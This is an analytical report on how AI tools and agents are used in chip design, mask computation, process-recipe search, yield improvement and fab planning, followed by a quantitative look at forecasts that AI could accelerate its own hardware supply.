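Another program, PrefixRL, designs circuits for arithmetic. Its reward rises as a circuit gets smaller and uses less power, as long as the circuit is fast enough. A 64-bit adder from PrefixRL takes up 25% less area than one from standard design software. Nvidia's Hopper GPU contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits, according to *AI Reinvents Chip Design* in Communications of the ACM. The savings apply only to the circuits themselves, so if they occupied 2% of a die and each became 25% smaller, the die would shrink by 0.5%.

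Nvidia has also trained language models on its internal documents and the design code of all its GPUs. The models answer engineers' questions, write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports. Dally's team is trying to shorten verification as well, but he says designing a whole GPU from a single instruction remains a distant goal.

Analogue circuits are harder for AI to design than digital ones. Shawn Blanton of Carnegie Mellon University told Communications of the ACM that digital circuits suit machine learning because they are structured and easy to simulate. Analogue circuits are less regular, and an accelerator needs some of them for its fast links to memory and other chips.

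In May 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests code, had found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices. Google's engineers checked the small change that removed them and adopted it for a future TPU. But Google also said its ordinary design software had independently found the same simplification at a later step, so the finished chip may be no smaller than it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

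In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's models had greatly reduced the area of some components in the accelerator it is developing with Broadcom, even after engineers had optimised them. He said human designers could have found the same improvements, but perhaps a month later. He did not give figures for the area saved. If he is right, the main benefit was time saved, or a smaller chip by a fixed deadline.

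### Agents that design whole processors

Since late 2025, researchers have asked AI agents to carry out the whole design process, not just single steps. Krishna and colleagues gave Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification for a simple processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can carry out. The agent produced a finished layout in 12 hours.

The agent began by writing a design proposal and checking it by hand, one clock cycle at a time. It then wrote each part with its own tests. To check the whole processor, it ran programs on both the simulated design and Spike, a standard software model of a RISC-V processor, and compared the results. In one test, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agent found that instructions after a jump were running when the processor should have cancelled them, and it corrected the logic. Finally,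 it used open-source layout software to place the circuits and changed the code when signals arrived too late.

The resulting processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the specified 1.6. Its benchmark score was close to that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. The processor was never manufactured, and it could not be made exactly as designed because its layout uses an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process. Without its memory caches, it covers about 0.003 square millimetres, so about 285,000 copies would fit on an accelerator die of 800 square millimetres.

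The agent made mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid. It once assumed that fewer lines of code would mean a shorter signal path. When the specification didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed much slower processors. The model may also have seen public RISC-V designs during training. Verkor's team calls that objection "specious" but does not test it.

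Two months later, in *Design Conductor 2.0*, the same team (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) asked an improved version of the agent for a harder design, an accelerator that runs part of a language model and keeps some of the model's data compressed. The agent started from a published algorithm and a page of instructions, chose the architecture itself, and finished in 80 hours. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units. Verkor laid it out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, but tested it only in simulation.

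Verification and getting signals to arrive on time used the most computing, as they do in human projects. Many differences between the design's results and the software version's were harmless rounding, but the agent had to investigate each one, and it found a real error in a circuit for exponentials. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the full test used a text of only 64 tokens, while a realistic test might use 32,000. Krishna and colleagues say that human review has become the main bottleneck.

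The hardest part of verification is knowing what the right answer is. The RISC-V processor had Spike to check against, and the accelerator had existing software. A new GPU has thousands of interacting features, and no complete model of it exists until engineers write one. An agent that writes both the design and its tests can misunderstand the specification the same way in both, so the tests miss the error. A company can fix such an error in software with an update, but fixing it in a chip can require a new set of masks, which alone costs more than $30 million on N2.

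In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improved a simple processor and tested it on an FPGA board as well as in simulation. People set the goals, suggested major changes such as running several instructions at once, and decided when to stop. The agents' work log lists 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and only four runs on the board. The board runs test whether the logic works on hardware, but not how fast or small a manufactured chip would be.

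Academic groups have few ways to go further. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a system that verifies designs, lays them out with open-source software and prepares them for a shared manufacturing programme that Google sponsored, but Google has since stopped paying for such programmes. Wong and colleagues note that the only production process with a fully open design kit is a 130-nanometre one more than 20 years old. Kits for advanced nodes are confidential, so the best evidence on AI-designed accelerators will probably come from companies that want to sell them.

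Goldie and Mirhoseini, who worked on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design and use the resulting chips to improve AI. The company had no chip of its own when it launched in December 2025.

The table compares the main claims:

| System | What it produced | Did a fab make it? | Who measured the gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Layouts of TPU blocks | Yes | Google | Human experts and two commercial programs |
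| PrefixRL | Arithmetic circuits | Yes, in Hopper | Nvidia | Standard design software |
| AlphaEvolve | A simpler TPU circuit | Planned for a future TPU | Google | The engineers' version |
| OpenAI's models | Smaller components | Not when OpenAI made the claim | OpenAI | The engineers' versions, without figures |
| Design Conductor | A small processor | No | Verkor | The specification and a 2011 Celeron |
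| Design Conductor 2.0 | Part of an accelerator | No | Verkor | Existing software for the same algorithm |

In each case, the organisation that built the tool also measured the gain. Independent researchers have tested only AlphaChip in detail, and they got less favourable results than Google did.

### What an earlier tape-out is worth

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams using agents will complete the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026), an architect at the chip company Tenstorrent, predicts that many projects will take six to nine months. Chen says that problems that once took weeks to fix now often take days. Neither forecast is based on a completed commercial chip.

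Even if they are right, the time until customers receive a chip would fall by a smaller percentage than design time. Suppose design takes 24 months, the first silicon another three, and production and packaging six, for a total of 33 months if the chip needs no corrections. If agents cut design to six months, a 75% reduction, the total falls to 15 months, a 55% reduction.

The finished chip competes for the same wafers, but each wafer does more useful work from an earlier date. If a company receives 10,000 wafers a month and its new design does 30% more computing per wafer, launching six months early provides as much extra computing as 18,000 wafers of the old design (10,000 × 6 × 0.3). The gain stops growing at the original launch date, unless the next design is also early. The company also needs wafers on the right node by the new date, and it may have booked its wafers years ahead.

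### What a smaller design is worth

Reducing a chip's area has a more direct effect when wafers are scarce, as N3 wafers were in 2026. If a wafer holds 60 dies, cutting the design's area by 10% raises that to about 67 (60 ÷ 0.9), ignoring the waste at the wafer's edge.

| | Original design | 10% less area | Original design, earlier tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
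| Dies per wafer | 60 | 66.7 | 60 |
| Dies per month | 600,000 | about 667,000 | 600,000 |

The smaller design fits about 11% more dies on each wafer. The number of working dies rises by more than that, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a fault. If 70% of the original dies work and faults occur at random, about 72.5% of the smaller ones will work. That gives 48.4 working dies per wafer instead of 42, an increase of 15%.

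These extra dies are useful only if the company can also get enough memory and packaging. If it can't, its designers can keep the die at its original size and use the saved space for more arithmetic units. Each accelerator then does up to 11% more computing, provided its memory can supply data fast enough.

A 10% reduction in die area would be a large gain, given that moving from N3E to N2 increases density by 15–20%. If AI made circuits 25% smaller, as PrefixRL did with its adder, those circuits would have to cover 40% of the die to reduce its total area by 10%. Much of an accelerator is SRAM, which designers have less room to improve because its basic cells come from the foundry. For now, better arithmetic circuits seem more likely to save 1–2% of die area, which would still provide 1–2% more dies without new equipment.

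### More custom chips

Cheaper design could also make it worthwhile to build chips for narrower purposes. Verkor published its accelerator design on 7 May 2026, about six weeks after Google announced the compression algorithm behind it on 24 March. A chip built around a single algorithm can do more of that algorithm's work per wafer than a general-purpose GPU, but it may lose its value if AI companies switch to another method.

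AI design tools do not reduce the cost of masks. A set for N2 costs $30 million, which adds $3,000 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 10,000, but only $30 if it makes a million. Small custom projects will therefore often use older nodes. Verkor estimates the size of its accelerator for TSMC's 16-nanometre process and intends it for cars, drones and robots. Chips like these could reduce demand for advanced nodes somewhat, but they cannot replace the accelerators in data centres. Any new custom design on an advanced node draws on the same supply of wafers as those accelerators.

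Changing foundries now means redoing much of a chip's physical design. Faster design could make the switch easier and so give a company access to more wafers. NVCell already redraws Nvidia's cells for each new process, and Design Conductor 2.0 reworked an encryption circuit for two technologies, changing its internal structure to suit each. If agents could do the same for a full accelerator in a few months, a company that couldn't get enough wafers from TSMC could use spare capacity at Samsung or Intel much sooner. The new version would still need full verification, new masks and a process with good yields, and none of these systems has yet moved a commercial accelerator between foundries.

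## AI in the factory: masks, process recipes, yield and construction

After tape-out, a chip's progress depends on the foundry, whose engineers have to compute the masks, develop a recipe for each manufacturing step and find the causes of faults. When capacity runs short, the foundry also has to build more fabs. Chipmakers already use AI for some of this work and are starting to try it for planning fabs.

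### Computing the masks

A mask that copied the intended pattern exactly would print the wrong shapes. Light spreads as it passes the mask's tiny features, so each feature affects how its neighbours print. Lines come out too short, corners become round, and a line standing alone prints at a different width from the same line in a dense group. The foundry therefore works backwards from the shape it wants on the wafer to a mask that will produce it, a process called computational lithography.

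Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, describe how mask correction has changed. Engineers first took corrections from tables, which worked for features of 180 to 250 nanometres but became unmanageable as features shrank. Since 2001, software has simulated the printed pattern and adjusted the mask to fit. A more thorough method, inverse lithography, treats the mask as a grid of pixels and optimises the whole grid together. It prints more accurately, but the calculation takes so long that foundries have mainly used it for small problem areas. Its curved shapes are also hard to write onto a mask.

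In the ordinary method, software divides the edges of the pattern into short segments. It simulates the print, measures how far each edge falls from its target, moves the segments, checks that a mask maker could still produce the new mask, and repeats the process. A typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time or more, according to Nvidia (2024).

#### What cuLitho speeds up

Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this work from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs. Simulating the light takes about half the running time, so even an instant simulation would only double the overall speed. Nvidia also had to rewrite the rest of the calculation, most of which deals with the geometry of billions of shapes.

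Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, a joint paper from Nvidia and imec, measure the gain from GPUs and the gain from AI separately:

| Method | Speed relative to CPUs | Time for a job that takes CPUs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 1 | 100 hours |
| cuLitho on GPUs | 34 times | 2.9 hours |
| cuLitho on GPUs, with AI | 57 times | 1.8 hours |

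GPUs and the rewritten software save 97 of the 100 hours, and AI saves about one more. The AI is a neural network trained on finished masks. It generates a nearly correct draft of a new mask, so the ordinary software needs only half as many rounds to finish it. Because that software still makes the final corrections and checks, a poor draft should lengthen the work rather than result in a bad mask. The comparison excludes the network's training time.

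Cutting the remaining time by about 40% is still useful for a foundry that already owns the GPUs. In *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing*, Nvidia's Vivek Singh argues that the combined speed will let foundries apply inverse lithography to whole chips.

The speed test covered 25 layouts with a total area of 22 square millimetres, about 3% of a large accelerator die. Imec also printed wafers with the new masks, and the patterns stayed acceptable over a focus range of 80 nanometres instead of 59. The average error in line width fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nanometres. However, the cuLitho masks had corrections for three focus settings and the CPU masks for only one, so the better prints came from a more thorough calculation, which the GPUs made practical. A wider focus range should help yield, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not measure yield.

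#### The gain at TSMC

In 2024, Nvidia said that joint tests with TSMC and Synopsys ran 45 to 60 times faster than on CPUs. In June 2026, with cuLitho in use at TSMC, Nvidia (2026) reported a much smaller gain, a 20–50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" for the same cost of ownership.

Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, but cost is probably a large part of it. GPU servers are expensive, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a 57-fold speedup cuts the computing cost per mask layer only 5.7-fold. TSMC may also have compared cuLitho with newer CPUs, or counted work that cuLitho doesn't speed up. The 20–50% figure is the better guide to what foundries gain today, although it also comes from Nvidia.

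The same cost estimate assumes a foundry that processes 30 full-size mask layers a day, which would require 40,690 CPU servers. At that rate, an illustrative set of 90 masks would occupy all the servers for three days. Real masks may wait longer because many customers share the servers. Faster calculation could plausibly save between a few days and two weeks of the 8 to 12 weeks between tape-out and first silicon.

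Faster mask correction could save more time during the development of a new node, because many process changes force engineers to correct the masks again. If ten such revisions each held up the team for five fewer days, the node would be ready seven weeks earlier. That is about 3% of a five-year project, and most of the saving would come from GPUs rather than AI.

### Finding process recipes

Each step in the fab has a recipe, a combination of settings such as pressure, gas flow, power and temperature. An engineer developing a recipe typically tests about a hundred of the many trillions of possible combinations. Toolmakers and chipmakers would like algorithms to find good recipes with fewer tests.

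#### The Lam Research experiment

Lam Research makes machines that etch wafers and deposit films on them. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam set up a contest between engineers and algorithms to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe consisted of 11 settings, and a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Contestants had to keep trying until all six measurements met their targets. A randomly chosen recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

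The score was the total cost of the search, based on what real tests cost. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Three engineers with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one year took part. The best of them reached the target for $105,000.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of how the settings affect the result, including its uncertainty in each region. It then picks the next test by balancing settings predicted to work well against settings where the estimate is uncertain. Kanarik and colleagues ran three such algorithms 100 times each, starting each run with 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching.

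| Who chose the recipes | Cost of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | less than $105,000 in only 13 of 300 runs |
| Best engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median of 100 runs) |

The algorithms spent too much money testing useless ranges of settings. The engineers made quick progress at first because they knew roughly how a plasma behaves, but then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. In the combined method, the algorithm started with the best engineer's tests and a narrower range of settings. The narrower range alone raised the chance that randomly chosen settings would succeed from 0.003% to 0.27%.

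The timing of the handover mattered. If the engineer stopped very early, using the engineer and then the algorithm usually cost more than using the engineer alone. If the engineer continued for too long, the extra tests cost money without helping the algorithm. Kanarik and colleagues found the best moment by trying five handover points, which a real project can't afford to do. They don't know how to identify it in advance.

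The contest measured cost, but its results also give a rough idea of the time saved. If the winner's batches averaged four recipes, as the engineers' batches did overall, $105,000 paid for 84 recipes. The combined method's $52,000 would pay for 26 to 42, depending on batch size. A real test takes half a day, according to slides from Lam Research, so the search would take 13 to 21 days on one machine instead of 42.

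Saving three or four weeks on one recipe is useful, but a process has hundreds of steps and many engineers work on them in parallel. The saving would bring the whole node forward only if other work was waiting for that recipe. The result also comes from a simulation of one etching step, which leaves out the drift and wafer-to-wafer differences of a real machine. Real tests would be noisier, which could make the last adjustments harder for the algorithm too.

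#### What followed

Lam said it was building the lessons into its development work, according to a press release reposted as *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). Its slides also describe a neural network trained on 240,533 etching simulations.

*EPreNet*, a 2026 paper, extends the approach with a neural network that predicts the shape of an etched feature, whereas most earlier models predicted only a few key measurements. Accuracy is still a problem. One earlier model that the paper cites predicted etching errors on flat patterns with an average relative error just below 15%. A model like that can rule out bad recipes, but engineers would still need to test real wafers to make the final choice.

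A 2026 review, *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, collects work that combines AI with physical simulation of devices and manufacturing. In one example, GPT-4 and a conventional machine-learning model guide the design of organic transistors, which are very different from the silicon transistors in an accelerator.

Researchers have also let machines run real experiments. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026) describes an automated system that used Bayesian optimisation to grow better films of gallium oxide, an experimental semiconductor. The system adjusted the temperature, the power and the flows of two gases. The researchers then extracted a rule from the results, and in 58 runs by hand, a person using a strategy based on that rule made a film nearly as good as the machine's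 best.

Kanarik and colleagues raised the concern that engineers may not trust a recipe they can't explain. The engineers in their study changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their choices, so that they could explain the effect, while the algorithms changed many at once and gave no reasons. The gallium oxide work suggests that an automated search can sometimes produce a rule that people can understand and use. But growing one film with four settings is far simpler than developing a production process, where each step affects later ones.

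TSMC's clearest reported gain in this area is in chemistry simulations for new materials, which Nvidia says its software makes 50 times faster on average. As with masks, this figure measures faster calculation on GPUs, not how much sooner TSMC finds a material that works in production.

### Yield and daily operation

#### Finding defects

Fabs take images of wafers between steps and look for particles, broken lines and unwanted connections. Identifying each mark is the difficult part, because many are harmless and different defects have different causes. Engineers label example images, and a vision model learns from them to classify new marks. If the model recognises a pattern that usually comes from a certain machine, engineers can stop that machine before it damages more wafers.

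Nvidia reports that TSMC's vision models now detect nanometre-scale defects better and need less relabelling and retraining when the process or the inspection tools change. The reduction in relabelling and retraining matters most on a new node, where the process keeps changing and there are few examples of each defect. Nvidia does not report detection rates or the effect on yield.

#### Predicting measurements

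Measuring every wafer after every step would take far too long, so a fab measures only a sample. A machine that drifts out of adjustment can therefore process many wafers before anyone notices. Sensors in the machine record temperature, pressure, gas flow and other values for each wafer, and a model uses these readings to estimate film thickness or line width. The fab can then measure the wafers that look suspicious, or adjust the machine for the next wafer.

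TSMC uses machine learning to select useful inputs for such models from hundreds of thousands of process parameters across thousands of steps. Nvidia reports a "significant reduction in process variation" as a result but gives no figure. Less variation should raise yield or make chips more uniform in speed and power use.

#### Scheduling the tools

A wafer returns to the same types of machine many times, so wafers at different stages compete for each machine. Some wafers must also reach the next step within a time limit, before their surface changes. Scheduling software decides which batch goes next, and GPUs let it compare more schedules before conditions in the fab change. Nvidia says this has brought "notable improvements in fab productivity" at TSMC, but again gives no number.

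Finishing each wafer sooner doesn't raise monthly output, so scheduling adds wafers only if it keeps the bottleneck machines running. In some fabs, those are the EUV scanners.

TSMC is also improving productivity at its fabs in all regions, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Together with the high output of its N3 lines, this is better evidence than a vendor's general claim, because it concerns working fabs. But it doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of ordinary engineering and converting older lines.

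#### How a yield gain acts like extra wafers

If a fab makes 10,000 wafers a month and raises its yield from 70% to 77%, it gets as many working dies as 11,000 wafers would have given before, without extra cleanroom space or scanners. The gain depends on the starting yield. The table shows the gain if AI helps engineers remove 10% of all faults, assuming that faults occur at random and any fault ruins a die.

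| Yield before | Yield after | Extra working dies | Equivalent for a fab making 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 46.8% | 8.8% | 880 wafers a month |
| 70% | 72.5% | 3.6% | 360 wafers a month |
| 90% | 91.0% | 1.1% | 110 wafers a month |
| 98% | 98.2% | 0.2% | 20 wafers a month |

AI can therefore raise yields most on new nodes and large dies, where they are lowest, and almost not at all in CoWoS packaging, where they are already above 98%. The gain for accelerators is also smaller than the table suggests, because designers already sell many faulty dies with the damaged part switched off. Removing the fault would make those dies better but wouldn't increase the number available to sell.

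If TSMC makes about 170,000 N3 wafers a month, raising yield from 70% to 72.5% across all products would equal some 6,000 extra wafers a month. That would be useful during a shortage because TSMC wouldn't have to wait for a new fab. It could not keep repeating such gains, however, since yield can't exceed 100%.

Reaching a good yield sooner could be worth more. Suppose a new fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and would normally average a 50% yield for six months before reaching 70%. If AI helped it reach 70% from the first month, it would gain as many working dies as about 34,000 wafers yield at 70% (20,000 × 6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.7). The gain would stop after six months, when the fab would have reached 70% anyway.

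Faster yield learning shortens only part of the ramp. Much of the rest consists of installing and qualifying more machines. A better model can help engineers find a badly adjusted machine, but it can't speed up the delivery of new ones.

### Digital models of fabs, and robots

#### What a digital model can save

A digital model of a fab, often called a digital twin, combines the layout of the building with data on its machines, pipes, cables and the movement of wafers. Engineers can use it to check whether a pipe will run through the space a machine needs, or whether a layout will create queues. If they find such a problem before installation, contractors don't have to take apart finished work.

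Much of this is conventional 3D design and simulation. AI can help by suggesting layouts or preparing the data. SK Telecom, which belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, plans to use AI agents to turn equipment and floor-plan data into usable models of chip fabs, according to R&D World's *SK Telecom deploying NVIDIA Omniverse libraries in semiconductor fab digital twins*. That could save engineers a lot of tedious work, since each machine's data may come in a different format.

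TSMC's model, FabTwin, is at an early stage. It would compare tool layouts before TSMC commits money to them. Nvidia said in June that TSMC is "exploring" Nvidia's software for the project. Nvidia claims that the approach "vastly improves planning efficiency", but it gives no figure for the time saved and names no fab that opened earlier.

The possible time saving depends on what else is delaying the fab. If pipework is late while the machines are already in storage, avoiding a month of rework can bring production forward by a month. If the cleanroom is ready before the machines arrive, avoiding that rework saves money but no time.

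Saving a month would be valuable if it moved the entire production ramp forward. For a fab that will eventually make 20,000 wafers a month, this would add 20,000 wafers in total. The gain occurs once per fab, unless the company uses the time saved to start its next fab earlier.

#### What robots could do

Fabs already use automated vehicles on overhead rails to carry wafers between machines. Robots could also do some construction and installation work, which might help where welders and pipe fitters are scarce. If robots did a tenth of the work on a large fab, contractors would need 900 to 1,200 fewer people over a 20-month project.

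If every task took a tenth less time, 20 months of building would fall to 18. The real saving would probably be smaller, because concrete still has to harden, inspectors have to approve the work, and people have to prepare and supervise the robots. Robots that can do only simple lifting also would not ease the shortage of specialist welders.

#### How to tell whether AI has saved time

Opening dates alone can't show whether AI sped up a fab's construction. If TSMC opens its additional N3 fab in Tainan as quickly as it plans, experienced crews and a design it can copy could explain the speed without AI.

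Comparing two similar fabs on the same site, one planned with the new tools and one without, would give better evidence. A company could also publish how much rework it avoided and whether that rework would have delayed production. Neither Nvidia's nor R&D World's account of the digital models includes such a comparison. For now, the claim that these tools speed up construction is plausible but not backed by measurements.

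### What makes factories hard for AI

#### Secret and scattered data

Process recipes are among a foundry's most valuable secrets. A toolmaker understands its own machine but may never learn how many of a customer's finished chips worked. The chipmaker, which has those results, may not know exactly how the machine's control software works. An AI company outside the industry has neither kind of information. Models for process recipes therefore have much less data to learn from than language models, which could train on a large part of the public internet.

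Even within one company, the data are hard to combine. Inspection images, sensor readings and electrical tests come from different systems at different times, and someone has to match the records for each wafer. Old data also become less useful when engineers change the process. TSMC is best placed to solve these problems because it processes so many wafers, but its competitors are unlikely to benefit from what it learns.

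#### Few and costly experiments

Game-playing programs can practise on millions of games, while a process engineer may get a hundred tests. Kanarik and colleagues call this a "little data" problem. They expect it to persist even with better algorithms, because small interactions between settings start to matter close to the target, and engineers need new measurements to learn about them.

The algorithms were weak in 2023 partly because they started with no knowledge. Kanarik and colleagues suggest giving them data from similar processes or equations from physics, so that the algorithms could take over from the engineer earlier. Current language models might also supply some general knowledge of plasma chemistry, but they would lack much of what an experienced engineer knows about a particular machine, because companies don't publish it.

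#### Waiting for wafers

A test of one etching step can take half a day, but some faults appear only in electrical tests of the finished wafer. A full run takes so long that a team can do only about fifteen, one after another, in a five-year project.

AI can help by shortening the analysis after each run or by reducing the number of runs. Cutting a week of analysis from each run would save about 15 weeks over the whole project, while reaching the goal in 12 runs instead of 15 would save a year. Saving a year would be enough to change TSMC's schedule for new nodes, if customers' designs and the fabs were also ready. The Lam result gives some reason to think this is possible, since the combined method needed far fewer tests. But Lam tested a single step, and a whole process has many more interacting settings.

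#### The risk of changing a working line

A new process setting can ruin many wafers before anyone notices. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month sends about 670 through each stage every day. Assuming 60 dies per wafer, a 70% yield and two dies per accelerator, losing one day's wafers would remove enough dies for about 14,000 accelerators.

Fabs therefore have good reason to approve changes slowly, even when a model is usually right. They can limit the risk by having software suggest changes at first rather than make them, trying each change on a few wafers, and allowing automatic adjustments only within a narrow range. These precautions take time, particularly when a change's effect shows up only in the final tests.

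### How far simulation and automation can help

Simulation is the best way to reduce the cost of experiments. By Lam's figures, one simulated etch costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes, so the $1,000 for a single real test would pay for about 9,000 simulations. A company can run many simulations at once, and an algorithm's worst mistakes in them don't put wafers at risk.

A simulator can be useful without being perfectly accurate. Lam used its simulator to learn when engineers should hand over to algorithms, which didn't require predicting the exact shape of every hole. Choosing a recipe for production requires more precision, because if the simulator leaves out an effect that occurs in the real machine, an algorithm may find a recipe that works only in the simulator.

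In *Manufacturing Intelligence*, Shiely argues that engineers will need real measurements to keep simulations accurate, and that measurement capacity and the time people need to judge results will become more important limits. Shiely works for Siemens EDA, which sells simulation software and so benefits if AI increases its use. Still, the argument fits experience with chip-design agents, where human review had already become a bottleneck.

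Automated laboratories help most with short, independent experiments, such as growing a film and measuring it in the same system. They can run overnight and choose the next test as soon as a result arrives. A chipmaker could use them to select materials and starting recipes before a full process exists. Testing how hundreds of steps work together requires running wafers through the fab, and an automated system has to wait as long for those wafers as an engineer would.

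## Forecasts of AI speeding up its own hardware supply

So far, AI has shortened individual tasks in chip design and manufacturing, but nobody has shown that it brought forward a new node or fab. Some forecasters expect far more once AI can do all of a chip engineer's work. The most detailed argument for this is in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

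### Three loops and their delays

AI that can do AI research could help build a better AI, which would then do the research better still. Forethought splits this process into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other programs while the chips stay the same. In the chip technology loop, it improves the chips, and in the chip production loop, it helps build more factories.

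| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds that the loop accelerates alone | Odds with the loops above it | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about three months to train a model | 50% | – | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and others | months to adapt fabs, many months to make chips | 65% | 75% | a millionfold |
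| Chip production | All work to build, supply and run fabs | years to build fabs | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold with energy available on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers, AI companies can collect data on their own engineers, and results come back quickly. Chip research would follow, because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice outside the AI companies, and checking an idea often takes a physical experiment. Construction and factory work would come last because they need advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

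Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The odds apply only after AI has taken over all of the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation and conflict, so the 65% is not the chance that AI will speed up chip development by some date.

"Many months" is also a short delay for a loop that covers all of chip technology. A new GPU design can go straight onto an existing production line, but a better EUV scanner helps only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. A new process node takes TSMC five to seven years. Forethought acknowledges the slower parts but argues that AI would speed up the quick parts first, and that the resulting progress would then shorten the slow ones. This is plausible for delays caused by a shortage of ideas, but it is harder to see how that progress would shorten the months a wafer spends in the fab.

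### When progress accelerates

Progress speeds up once when AI takes over a loop. For it to keep accelerating, each doubling of the research input has to more than double the output. The output of the chip technology loop is computing power, which runs the AI researchers and so becomes the next round's input.

Let *r* be the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once. Suppose the first doubling of chip performance takes 24 months and doubles the company's number of AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work, so with twice the researchers it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long.

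| *r* | Work for the second doubling, compared with the first | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 21 months | 19 months |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 14 months | 8 months |

If *r* is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought's central estimate of *r* for software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range spans one, so Forethought gives the software loop only even odds of accelerating. Its historical estimate for chips is 5.

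The calculation leaves out every delay in the loop. By the third doubling in the last row, the half-year from blank wafer to shipment would take up most of the eight months. So chip research could accelerate if *r* is high, but how fast it gets depends on manufacturing.

### What Moore's law shows

Forethought's figure of 5 means that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. That seems to conflict with a well-known economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020). It found that maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

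The two results agree closely. In those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives 5 doublings of output for each doubling of research.

Bloom and colleagues show that chip research became harder, but it did so too slowly to stop a loop of this kind. Research effort grew by about 7% a year, while transistor counts grew by about 41% a year. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as transistor counts, progress would have accelerated. Unlike the number of human researchers, the number of AI researchers could grow as chips improve, if AI companies use the extra computing power to run them.

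More recent progress also looks consistent with an *r* above one. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs roughly 200 times better, so it offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years. *r* would be below one only if research effort had grown more than 37-fold in that time, and the industry's research budgets have grown far less than that.

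During a shortage, however, computing per dollar overstates progress. The GB300 uses two large dies where the P100 used one. That works for a buyer with a fixed budget, but a company with a fixed allocation of wafers needs more computing from each wafer. According to TSMC's figures, its next major nodes will raise computing per wafer by only 5–11% a year, before any gains from better chip design.

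Forethought thinks chips could improve about 100-fold before current technology reaches its physical limits, and a millionfold only with very different hardware. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the efficiency of AI chips grew by a factor of 1.35 a year. At that rate, a 100-fold improvement would take about 15 years. If AI sped up chip research, the industry would reach that limit sooner and would then need a different technology to keep improving chips.

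### When AI supplies thought but not experiments

The figure of 5 covers every input to hardware research, including laboratories, machines and test wafers, but more AI researchers would increase only the thinking. Bloom and colleagues' 18-fold increase also includes equipment, because they measured research spending and converted it into an equivalent number of researchers.

A common formula in economics shows how much this matters:

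**research = thinking^a × experiments^(1 − a)**

Here *a* is the weight of thinking, between zero and one. If AI doubles the thinking and the number of experiments stays the same, research rises by a factor of 2^*a*, and output doubles 5 × *a* times.

| Weight of thinking | Doublings of output when only thinking doubles | Does progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 0.2 | 1 | no, but it stays steady |
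| 0.1 | 0.5 | no |

Under this formula, progress accelerates if thinking has a weight of only slightly more than a fifth, which helps explain why Forethought still thinks acceleration is likely after restricting the estimate to what AI could supply. That restriction and the limits on further improvement are presumably why it puts the probability at 65% and not much higher.

The formula assumes, though, that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. With a weight of 0.5, a thousand times as much thinking would produce 32 times as much research with no additional wafers. But in a fab, adding AI researchers stops helping once the experiments are planned as well as they can be. If waiting for wafers takes up half of a node's development time, unlimited thinking can at most double the speed of development.

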